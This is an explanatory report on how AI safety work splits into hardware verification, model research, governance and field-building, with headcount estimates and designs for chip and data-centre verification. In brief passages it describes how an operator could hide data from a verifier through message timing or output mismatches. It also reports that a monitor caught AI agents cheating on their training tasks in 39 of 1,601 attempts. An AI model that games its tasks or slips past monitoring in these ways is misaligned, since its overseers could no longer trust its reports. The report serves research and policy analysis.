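# Division of labour among AI safety organisations: hardware, model research, governance and field-building

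## The kinds of AI safety organisation and how many people they employ

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. In the early 2000s one or two small institutes did this work. By 2025 about 1,100 people worked on it full time in non-profits, companies, university groups and government offices, according to the fullest public count. Their jobs vary widely. An engineer who builds a tamper-resistant enclosure for a chip and a lawyer who drafts reporting duties for AI companies both work on AI safety. Each one's work is of limited use alone, because nobody can enforce the lawyer's rules without some way of checking compliance, and the enclosure can only help with checking if there are rules to comply with.

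Most of the work falls into four kinds. Hardware-layer research deals with the chips, servers and data-centre equipment that can show or limit how people use AI computing power. It produces designs and prototypes for verification, which means checking a company's or a state's claims about its AI without having to trust the claimant. Many of the designs are hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), features inside an AI chip or attached to it that verify or enforce a rule about its use. Some products already on sale have similar but cruder features. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for grant applications, gives the example of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which restricts cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards to keep them available for gamers.

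*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), with rules that the parties to an agreement could update after the chip leaves the factory and protection meant to resist tampering even by states. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, published two papers on the hardware layer in April 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Think tanks make the case for such equipment to governments. For example, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP)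 in Washington, describes a developer proving that its model passed certain safety tests without revealing sensitive information.

Model-centric safety work is research on AI models themselves. It produces training methods that make models behave better, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability results (explanations of a model's behaviour from its internal computations). METR and Apollo Research specialise in evaluations, and the company Goodfire works on interpretability.

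Governance work covers research, drafting, advice and advocacy on the rules and institutions that bind AI developers and states. Its products include draft laws, technical standards and briefings for officials. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) do research, while ControlAI campaigns.

Field-building organisations, the fourth kind, recruit, train and connect people for the other three, and help new organisations start. MATS pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, BlueDot runs courses and supports founders, and Kairos helps students who run university AI safety groups.

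Several important organisations do more than one of these kinds of work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, employ both model researchers and policy staff. Government institutes also combine roles. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models and advises on rules. University centres range from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which is mostly technical, to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, where philosophers and policy researchers work alongside people who build tests. Funders such as Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, do little of the work directly but have a large influence on which work gets done.

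### Other ways to draw the lines

An earlier scheme from inside the field also has four groups, but different ones: strategy, governance, technical and movement building. Its author compared strategy to a government's executive, which makes long-term plans, governance to a foreign ministry, the technical group to a cybersecurity agency, and movement building to the personnel office. Strategy is more general than governance. "We should review semiconductor supply chains" counts as strategy, whereas a recommendation that a particular organisation stop exporting semiconductors to a particular country counts as governance.

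Both of those examples concern chips, but the scheme has no separate group for hardware. Its definition of technical work mentions "interactions of hardware, software and operators", so a person who designs secure chips is counted in the same group as a person who studies a language model's internal computations. The two have different training, suppliers and test equipment, and a shortage of secure-chip designers would not show up in the group's total.

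One reader of the proposal objected to the separate strategy group, arguing that people in governance already thought about the overall plan as well as specific rules. The reader preferred a three-way split into governance, alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend) and field-building. The objection has some merit, but without a strategy group, some work has no obvious place. Forecasting when powerful systems will arrive, or deciding which problem should get the next million dollars, is neither rule-making nor model research. The division by hardware, models, governance and field-building mostly counts that work as governance. The earlier scheme, for its part, obscures the role of funders by putting them under movement building with the people who run student groups.

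"Model-centric" is also a very broad label, and people who work under it disagree about what it covers. In June 2026 a forum post, *PSA*, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. The post, whose two authors do not work on alignment, listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group named Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It described most other work as indirect: tests of capabilities, risk assessments, policy, demonstrations of misbehaviour, and control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is untrustworthy). A reply put the number of people on "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, counting research on how to supervise models at scale, on interpretability, and on how honesty learned in training carries over to new situations. The two authors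 then softened their wording and granted that the line between direct and indirect work is debatable.

Estimates of how many people do model-centric safety work range from "almost nobody" to "a few hundred", mainly because people disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. Someone who expects them to work can include most of the people who study current models, while a sceptic would include only a few. A headcount can't settle that disagreement, so any total for model-centric staff should come with a note of what the counter believed.

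### The 2025 count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most complete public attempt at a headcount. It searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. It then estimated each organisation's full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person's full working time) from the team page on its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and described these estimates as intuitive guesses. It lists technical and non-technical organisations in separate tables.

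The first edition listed 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and 45 non-technical ones with 489. This rounds to 600 people still active in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in total. An equivalent estimate in 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

The author plotted the number of active organisations in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve. For technical organisations, an exponential fitted best, with the number of organisations growing 24% a year and staff 21%. At those rates, the number of organisations doubles in a little over three years and the number of staff in a little over three and a half. For non-technical organisations, a straight line fitted well, though growth was faster from about 2023. The corrected edition also gives non-technical growth as roughly 30% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a straight line,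 because a quantity that grows by a fixed number each year grows by a shrinking percentage.

The corrected edition came after a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice in the technical table, at 10 and at 40. The author removed the duplicate and entered Apart once at 30. His text now gives 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500. The tables have not fully caught up: the printed totals underneath are still the old ones, and the non-technical table still has 45 rows. The technical rows do add up to 629, although there are 69 of them and the text says 70. By category they break down like this:

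| Category in the technical table | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 16 | 200 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 15 | 87 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 4 | 18 |
| Ten smaller categories | 13 | 52 |

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the three largest categories by number of organisations are miscellaneous research, language-model safety and interpretability. The paper says the same three are the largest by staff, but its table puts evaluations third, with 100 people at three organisations: the UK institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). Counting only organisations would make evaluation look like a minor activity.

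Neither table has a category for hardware. The Institute for Progress and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative appear in neither table, and any hardware work at the listed organisations falls under other headings. The count therefore gives no figure for hardware staff, which doesn't mean that there are none.

The source covers field-building only slightly better. It counts 48 FTEs at MATS, the London Initiative for AI Safety, and Constellation, which hosts offices and programmes, and it classifies them all as miscellaneous technical research. It omits BlueDot and Kairos. Its figure of 600 technical researchers therefore includes some people whose job is to run fellowships and offices.

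### How far the numbers hold

Some of the sharpest criticism of the tables came from people who work at the organisations listed. A commenter from CHAI said his centre had 18 technical staff, where the table has 10. A commenter from CFI thought the table's figure of 25 for his centre was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI, which would make the figure about six. A third reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. These are errors of a third or more in individual rows, in both directions. The author accepted the point about CFI and explained that he had guessed what fraction of the staff to count at the broader centres.

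The CHAI commenter also objected, more basically, that the analysis counts only people at organisations that carry the AI safety label. Many academics do the same research without the label (safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences multiplied more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026). He said Chinese research groups were conspicuously missing from the technical count, including some that do advertise themselves as AI safety groups. The corrected technical table has one entry from mainland China, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. The commenter expected the undercount to outweigh the overcount, and the author largely agreed.

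Six organisations appear in both tables: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI. Their staff may have been divided between the tables rather than counted twice. The UK institute has 50 people under evaluations and 25 under governance, which looks like a deliberate split of one staff. The figures for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, are less clear. It has 5 people under forecasting in one table and 20 under forecasting in the other, and the 5 may be among the 20. Together, the two tables describe 108 distinct organisations.

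The non-technical total also depends on whether it includes government officials. The European AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models, is the largest entry, at 50. Together with the governance staff of the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it accounts for 85 of the 489, about one in six. These officials belong in a count of people who draft and enforce rules, but not in a count of independent advocates and researchers. At least one other tally of governance staff excludes government employees.

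The growth rates are weaker evidence than the totals. The author had no staff figures for past years, so he gave each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding. His data therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. His count for the technical field nearly doubles from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016 only because five groups were founded in 2016. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research then, and the author conceded that his figure was too high.

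The 21% growth figure therefore mostly reflects when organisations were founded, weighted by their current size, rather than hiring. Because the method overstates staff numbers in the early years, real staff growth was probably faster than 21%. However, defunct organisations are harder to find on the web than active ones, which biases the growth estimate upwards. The technical table records only three closures in 25 years, which seems low for a field of small non-profits.

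Comparing the 2022 estimate with the 2025 one has the same problem. A rise from 100 to 500 non-technical staff in three years would mean growth of about 71% a year, more than double the analysis's own rate, and much of that increase must come from a longer list of organisations. Another reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the current technical total might be 50 to 100% higher than estimated, or between 900 and 1,200. This inference is shaky because the author changed his method between editions. The old version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which by itself lowers the figures for earlier years.

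No one seems to have repeated the count for the whole field in 2026, and people who compile hiring data were still asking for a reliable figure that April. Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a newer count of safety staff at the leading AI companies. The companies had declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the full text, which ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%.

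The 2025 tables list 105 technical and governance staff at the first three of those companies. The two figures are compatible because they use different definitions. Glass.ai included security work and efforts to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, and it counted temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from what they publish.

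OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that her figures were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic objected that safety is part of every key team's job there, "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 table lists 40. Using Glass.ai's figure would add 79 people to the table, more than it lists for reinforcement-learning safety, AI security and agent foundations combined.

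## Hardware research: what it can verify, who does it and what it lacks

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised AI chips, or accelerators, working together in large data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons why this makes computing power easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A cluster big enough for frontier training is hard to hide. Governments can deny buyers chips, as they already do through export controls, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Inspectors can also measure computing power, for example in operations per second. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that the chip supply chain is highly concentrated, so checks would be needed at only a few points.

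However, counting chips provides less assurance than counting warheads, because the same accelerators can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Cankaya and colleagues describe computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material. An AI agreement would therefore need evidence of how chips are used as well as where they are.

### Locating a chip

Location verification is the simplest of the proposals. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smuggled chips work normally in the restricted countries. Satellite positioning is little help because a chip's owner can fake the signal. Researchers therefore prefer to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a message.

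A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the landmark measures how long the round trip takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A round trip of 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 km. Using several landmarks narrows the area further. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, asked for accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 km in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. That is often precise enough to identify the country, but too coarse to identify the building.

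The result is a signed statement that whoever holds the key is within a certain distance of a landmark. An owner who delays the replies can only make the chip look further away, so delay can't falsely prove that a chip is close, but it can distort an estimate that combines several distances. A more serious attack is to extract the key and put it in a decoy near the landmark. An early prototype also relied on trusting the server's ordinary processor, and Longview Philanthropy wanted someone to fix this by having the Nvidia chip sign the reply itself. In 2025 Longview still listed resistance to delay and to key theft among the open questions.

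Knowing a chip's location helps to enforce export controls, but it doesn't show what the chip computes. One proposed extension is offline licensing. The chip would need a signed licence that expires, and without a renewal it would slow down or lose functions. An authority could then use the location check to enforce the controls directly, by refusing licences to chips in restricted countries.

### Checking the work inside the chip's enclosure

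A FlexHEG goes further by monitoring what the accelerator does. It has two parts: a guarantee processor that checks this activity against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

Petrie and Aarne's most robust version puts the guarantee processor in the accelerator's data path, for example by modifying the component that connects the accelerator to the network. The processor can then check the data that passes without relying on what happens inside the accelerator. It also needs an accurate clock for rules that involve time. They work through the example of counting the arithmetic operations in a training run spread over many accelerators. A developer could use the count to prove that it had stayed under an agreed limit without showing anyone the model.

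The processor produces a signed claim for a rule about past work, and for a rule about future work it can also stop the accelerator from running anything that breaks the rule. The device accepts a rule update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have approved it.

To verify a claim about past work, the enclosure only needs to reveal tampering reliably enough that nobody could interfere with a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcing a promise about future work requires stronger protection, because the owner could openly break the enclosure and carry on. The enclosure must therefore permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker reaches the keys or the rules. Even a secure device could contain a backdoor hidden by its designers, or interrupt legitimate work with frequent false alarms.

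Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to data from Epoch AI. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If one had started when their report came out in April 2025, the changeover would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. But the report's design goal is deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies plan to build before 2030.

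That gap explains the interest in quicker but weaker versions. Engineers could fit a separately made guarantee processor to existing accelerators, perhaps in a spare expansion slot, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily. New firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device, would be quicker still, but it would depend on whatever physical security the accelerator already has.

Nobody yet knows what a FlexHEG would cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. These figures are targets for the designers, not price estimates.

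### Comparing declared work with a data centre's traffic

Checks can also sit outside the chip, using taps (devices that copy the traffic on a cable). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, examines both on-chip and cable-based checks. According to the report, tapping an individual chip's connections means handling terabytes a second, while links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second. Server links are also easier to tap because they have more open specifications and more modular parts.

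Cankaya and colleagues propose moving the tap out to the edge of the data centre. The operator first declares to the verifier what the data centre is running. All traffic to and from the outside world then passes through a gateway device, at a point where the data centre has normally already decrypted it.

The device first removes ways to hide data in messages. An operator could smuggle out the results of secret work by encoding them in parts of a message that carry no content, such as randomly chosen session numbers, or in the exact timing of the messages. The device overwrites those fields and releases messages on a fixed schedule. It needs random numbers to do this, and a party that controlled the numbers could use them to encode data. Each side's machine therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

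The device then calculates a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes at all. Only the hashes go to the verifier, while the operator stores the content. An optical splitter, which simply divides the light in a fibre, lets the operator see every bit that the verifier receives. Each side can check the other's equipment this way, so they don't need a chip that both trust.

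Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching content into a sealed facility, which reruns the computation and compares the results. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, so auditing a huge facility could be affordable.

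The weak point is the AI's output. Tiny rounding differences can make a rerun produce slightly different text, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheating operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the attacker controls all of its output. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day.

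Exact reruns would close most of this gap, and there has been progress towards them. Cankaya and colleagues cite software, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2026, that makes a large model's output repeatable with supposedly little loss of speed. Even with exact reruns, the gateway would make it hard to get results out but would not directly detect secret work inside the data centre, and a very short answer might still get through.

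Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, estimates the cost of taps at different points:

| Cables tapped | What the traffic shows | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | Instructions, requests and outputs | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Which models and datasets the chips load | About 0.3–0.5% |
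| Between chips, on optical links | Intermediate results of training and use | About 0.2–1.5% |

The first row looks robust. Even with a hundred times the expected traffic, the materials would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. But the $885,000 excludes the sealed facility for reruns, the guards and the engineers' time.

The third row covers only optical links. In many of the newest systems, dozens of chips in a rack communicate over copper, which a splitter can't tap. Tapping those links would require modifying the switches or signal boosters with the manufacturer's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start. Google can link more than 9,000 chips in a single group, so a whole frontier training run could finish without sending data through a tap placed between groups.

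Stock exchanges and military networks already use much of the technology, including taps that record every trade. The complete gateway is less developed. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it at about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

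The scheme also works only if nothing can leave the data centre by another route. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter as highly feasible within two years, and cites the START nuclear arms treaties as a precedent. Fences and cameras are enough to stop people carrying chips in or out, but they don't stop signals sent by radio, through the power lines or as heat. The gateway paper leaves that problem to other work.

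### Why a verified workload can still be dangerous

If these methods work, they can establish where chips are, how much computing they have done and whether an operator ran only what it declared, but not whether the resulting model is safe. A company could declare a training run honestly, stay under every limit and still end up with a model that deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave open which work an agreement should allow and whether the declared work complies.

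*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more ambitious. It proposes recording enough to identify every computation that a model performs. A machine could then check whether each model in use is on an approved list. Deciding whether a new model belongs on the list, or whether a conversation shows a forbidden use, takes judgement. The draft treats forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect.

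Someone who studies models has to make that judgement. Hardware can help keep it valid by showing that the model in use is the one the evaluators tested. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verification held in May, thought this was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know if an insider has altered their model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

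### The organisations and their overlapping staff

The work ranges from arguing for policy to building hardware. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made an early case for the approach in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, published a study of location verification by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne the same year. RAND works closer to the engineering. Its researchers have compared whole verification systems, and at the May workshop they presented ways to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and to test what a machine holds in its memory.

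Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab aims to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then into early prototypes. Its host, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists 16 people at the lab, most of them affiliates, and expects the lab's first design profile in late 2026. The initiative's earlier report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), outlines an arrangement much like the one above, combining simple checking hardware in each data centre with a separate, mutually verified data centre for the confidential calculations.

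Small companies make the parts. TamperSec develops tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is investigating whether a splitter leaves a strong enough signal at the speeds that AI data centres use. It has also begun experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way that a verifier can confirm. The cheaper taps inside the data centre work only if splitting does, so the case for them depends largely on Amodo's measurements.

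A few sponsors support these groups. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, commissioned the FlexHEG reports by Petrie and Aarne. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, funds research and brings the researchers together.

This list makes the field look larger than it is, because the same names recur. James Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG reports, attended one meeting for FLI and is also an affiliate of the Oxford lab. Naci Cankaya has worked under the names of MATS, the Oxford lab and MIRI. He is the lead author of the gateway paper and wrote the cost estimates and the system overview, so a mistake in his assumptions about traffic could affect several documents that seem to confirm each other independently.

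### The Berkeley workshop

FLI initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley, where about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits tried to agree on what to build. Cankaya described it in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, where he also said further work on network taps was due that month. If that work was the research note on taps, the workshop took place no later than April 2026.

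The participants mostly agreed on a first version. The operator would declare its work, and the verifier would check it using devices fitted outside the chips and a computing cluster that lets very little information out. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. For the near term, the group thus prioritised equipment that can go into existing data centres over new chips that might take most of a decade to spread.

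The engineers had not settled whether to use programmable network cards for demonstrations, which are easier to work with, or custom-programmed chips, which are more secure. Encrypted traffic was also an unresolved problem. Some participants thought that working verification would weaken the argument that no country can risk slowing down while its rivals continue. Others replied that governments currently want faster AI anyway, and that being able to verify a slowdown would not by itself change their minds.

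Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent, funding and people to coordinate it. He says it needs experts in data-centre networking, optics, cryptography and hardware security, as well as founders, salespeople, arms-control veterans and programme managers. A community in mainland China working on verification for treaties was "essentially nonexistent", although the technology is meant to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other. He was appealing for recruits, so he had reason to stress the shortages. But hiring elsewhere supports his account. Amodo, RAND and the start-up Lucid Computing were all looking that May for people to develop prototypes.

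The May workshop drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. The organisers held it alongside a major security conference and covered a wider range of methods, so the higher turnout doesn't mean the field had more than doubled.

### Dedicated money

Two funding calls supported this work. The first was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The fund expected to distribute $4.1 million, slightly more than the $1 million to $4 million it had planned, with $2.7 million coming from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from FLI and $0.4 million from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson.

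Three companies were to receive about three-quarters of the total: Earendil $1.34 million for two projects, on security layers and on standards, Amodo $1.23 million, and TamperSec $461,000. University groups in California, Oregon and Massachusetts were to share about $1 million, and the AI institute Mila and the Center for AI Safety were each to receive a small grant. Tallinn's money was all for the companies, and FLI's was all for the other recipients. Borgeson was to add a smaller sum to every grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of the grants might fall through for practical reasons.

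Longview's call, which closed in June 2025, was larger, offering $2 million to $10 million. Longview sought prototypes, enclosures that fit existing Nvidia hardware, teams to attack the designs, and workshops. It also offered to fund a research organisation devoted to building FlexHEGs. It wanted mechanisms that could be ready within one to five years, so it prioritised firmware updates and retrofits over new chip designs, much as the Berkeley group did.

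If both funders paid out the full amounts, the total would be between $6.1 million and $14.1 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.15% of what Colossus 1 cost.

### Objections and replies

The most common practical objection is that chips take too long to redesign. Retrofitting existing hardware addresses much of this problem, but it provides weaker protection or a less complete record. Researchers still depend on chip makers, because as more traffic moves onto copper inside the rack, outsiders can see less of it without a manufacturer's help.

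Tampering is harder to dismiss because whoever owns the data centre has years of physical access to the equipment and may have a government's resources. Longview concedes that a state willing to break the rules openly probably can't be stopped. But it argues that many states would want to cheat without getting caught, and that deterring them takes much less than perfect security. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain.

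This reply works only if the verifier can tell cheating from a malfunction. A hash that fails to match could mean cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but it won't deter cheating if the operator can always blame a malfunction. The system overview recommends finding out in advance which false alarms are typical and agreeing on a procedure for investigating any other mismatches, but no such procedure exists yet. The draft also assumes continuous physical guarding, because its author doubts that seals and sensors alone will be enough against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever.

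Critics may also worry about surveillance. Designers have tried to limit it. Location checks can hide the exact site, and the gateway sends the verifier only hashes. But the gateway also requires the operator to store its traffic, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement specifies. The verifier can't read the stored traffic, but a thief or the operator's own government might. Mechanisms that can switch chips off carry a different risk, because they give whoever controls the licences power over everyone who depends on the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one bloc of countries could exploit a deliberate flaw in a licensing system to restrict another bloc's chips.

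For the same reason, few states would accept a checking device designed by a rival. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the device together and justify each choice openly, or that each device contain two processors, one from each bloc, which must agree before the device does anything. Inspecting the finished chip is a poor substitute. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The gateway avoids the problem because it doesn't need a chip that both sides trust.

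Devices installed in declared data centres would not detect work done in a secret one. A reader of Cankaya's draft raised this problem in response to its claim that *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, arguing that the parties would at least need trustworthy tracking of where chips go. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but said he had left it out because the solutions were more political than technical. Aarne and Petrie suggest that those solutions might include oversight of chip production, an international registry of factories, chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies that look for violations. Some small stocks of unregistered chips would probably go undetected, which they think is tolerable because the most powerful models need far more chips.

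## Research on the models themselves: who does it and what it covers

Researchers who study models work on the safety of declared models, which hardware checks do not address. Their work covers alignment training, interpretability, evaluations, and safeguards and monitoring for models in use. Each requires a different mix of model access, computing power and skilled staff, which largely determines who can do it.

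### The main products and what they need

Alignment training changes the model itself. After training a model on huge amounts of text, a developer trains it further with examples and rewards that favour honest and harmless behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a trial on a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of the company's own alignment training. Training it on about 2,400 extra examples closed 65% of the gap between its score on a simulated audit and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Experiments like this need access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of many small models and retrain them on a single processor, but retraining a frontier model requires its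 developer's consent and far more computing power.

Interpretability researchers also need access to a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request. When Chen's team assigned AI agents to make a small model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to that direction. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access to frontier models, but in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire analyse its models during training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

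Evaluations can work with less access, but they take skilled staff. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR ran the model on its standard set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on METR's judgement calls in scoring, so the evaluation needed people to interpret the score as well as run the tasks.

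Safeguards limit what people can do with a model, and monitoring looks for misuse or misbehaviour while the model runs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined training the model to refuse certain requests with checks on its output as it writes, signals from users' accounts, and different levels of access for different users. Monitoring can also cover a developer's own AI agents. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to scan the records of 1,601 attempts by their agents to devise a training method, and it found cheating in 39. Outsiders can attack safeguards to find weaknesses, but only the company that serves a model sees its live traffic and users' accounts.

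### What conference papers show

Counting papers gives a different picture of the field from counting staff. A public dataset covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

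The classifier labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. The classifier also used only titles and abstracts, so part of the rise may come from authors who now describe similar work in safety terms, though that alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold increase.

| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
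|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check) | 164 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
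| Control | 9 |
| Seven other topics | 124 |

These figures are a poor guide to how much effort each topic receives. Interpretability had 122 FTEs and evaluations had 100 in the 2025 headcount, yet the dataset has 12 interpretability papers for every paper on dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often publish reports on their own websites, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much other safety work appears only in preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, so having only nine papers on control doesn't mean that few people work on it.

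The dataset can't show how much hardware research exists. None of its 17 topics is hardware, so any paper on secure chips that was classified as safety work had to go under another topic, perhaps policy and governance. Few such papers would have reached the classifier anyway, because hardware researchers mostly publish elsewhere. For example, the FlexHEG designs came out as commissioned reports, and the cost estimates for network taps came out as a research note. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also cites recent work on verifying limits on AI development as preprints.

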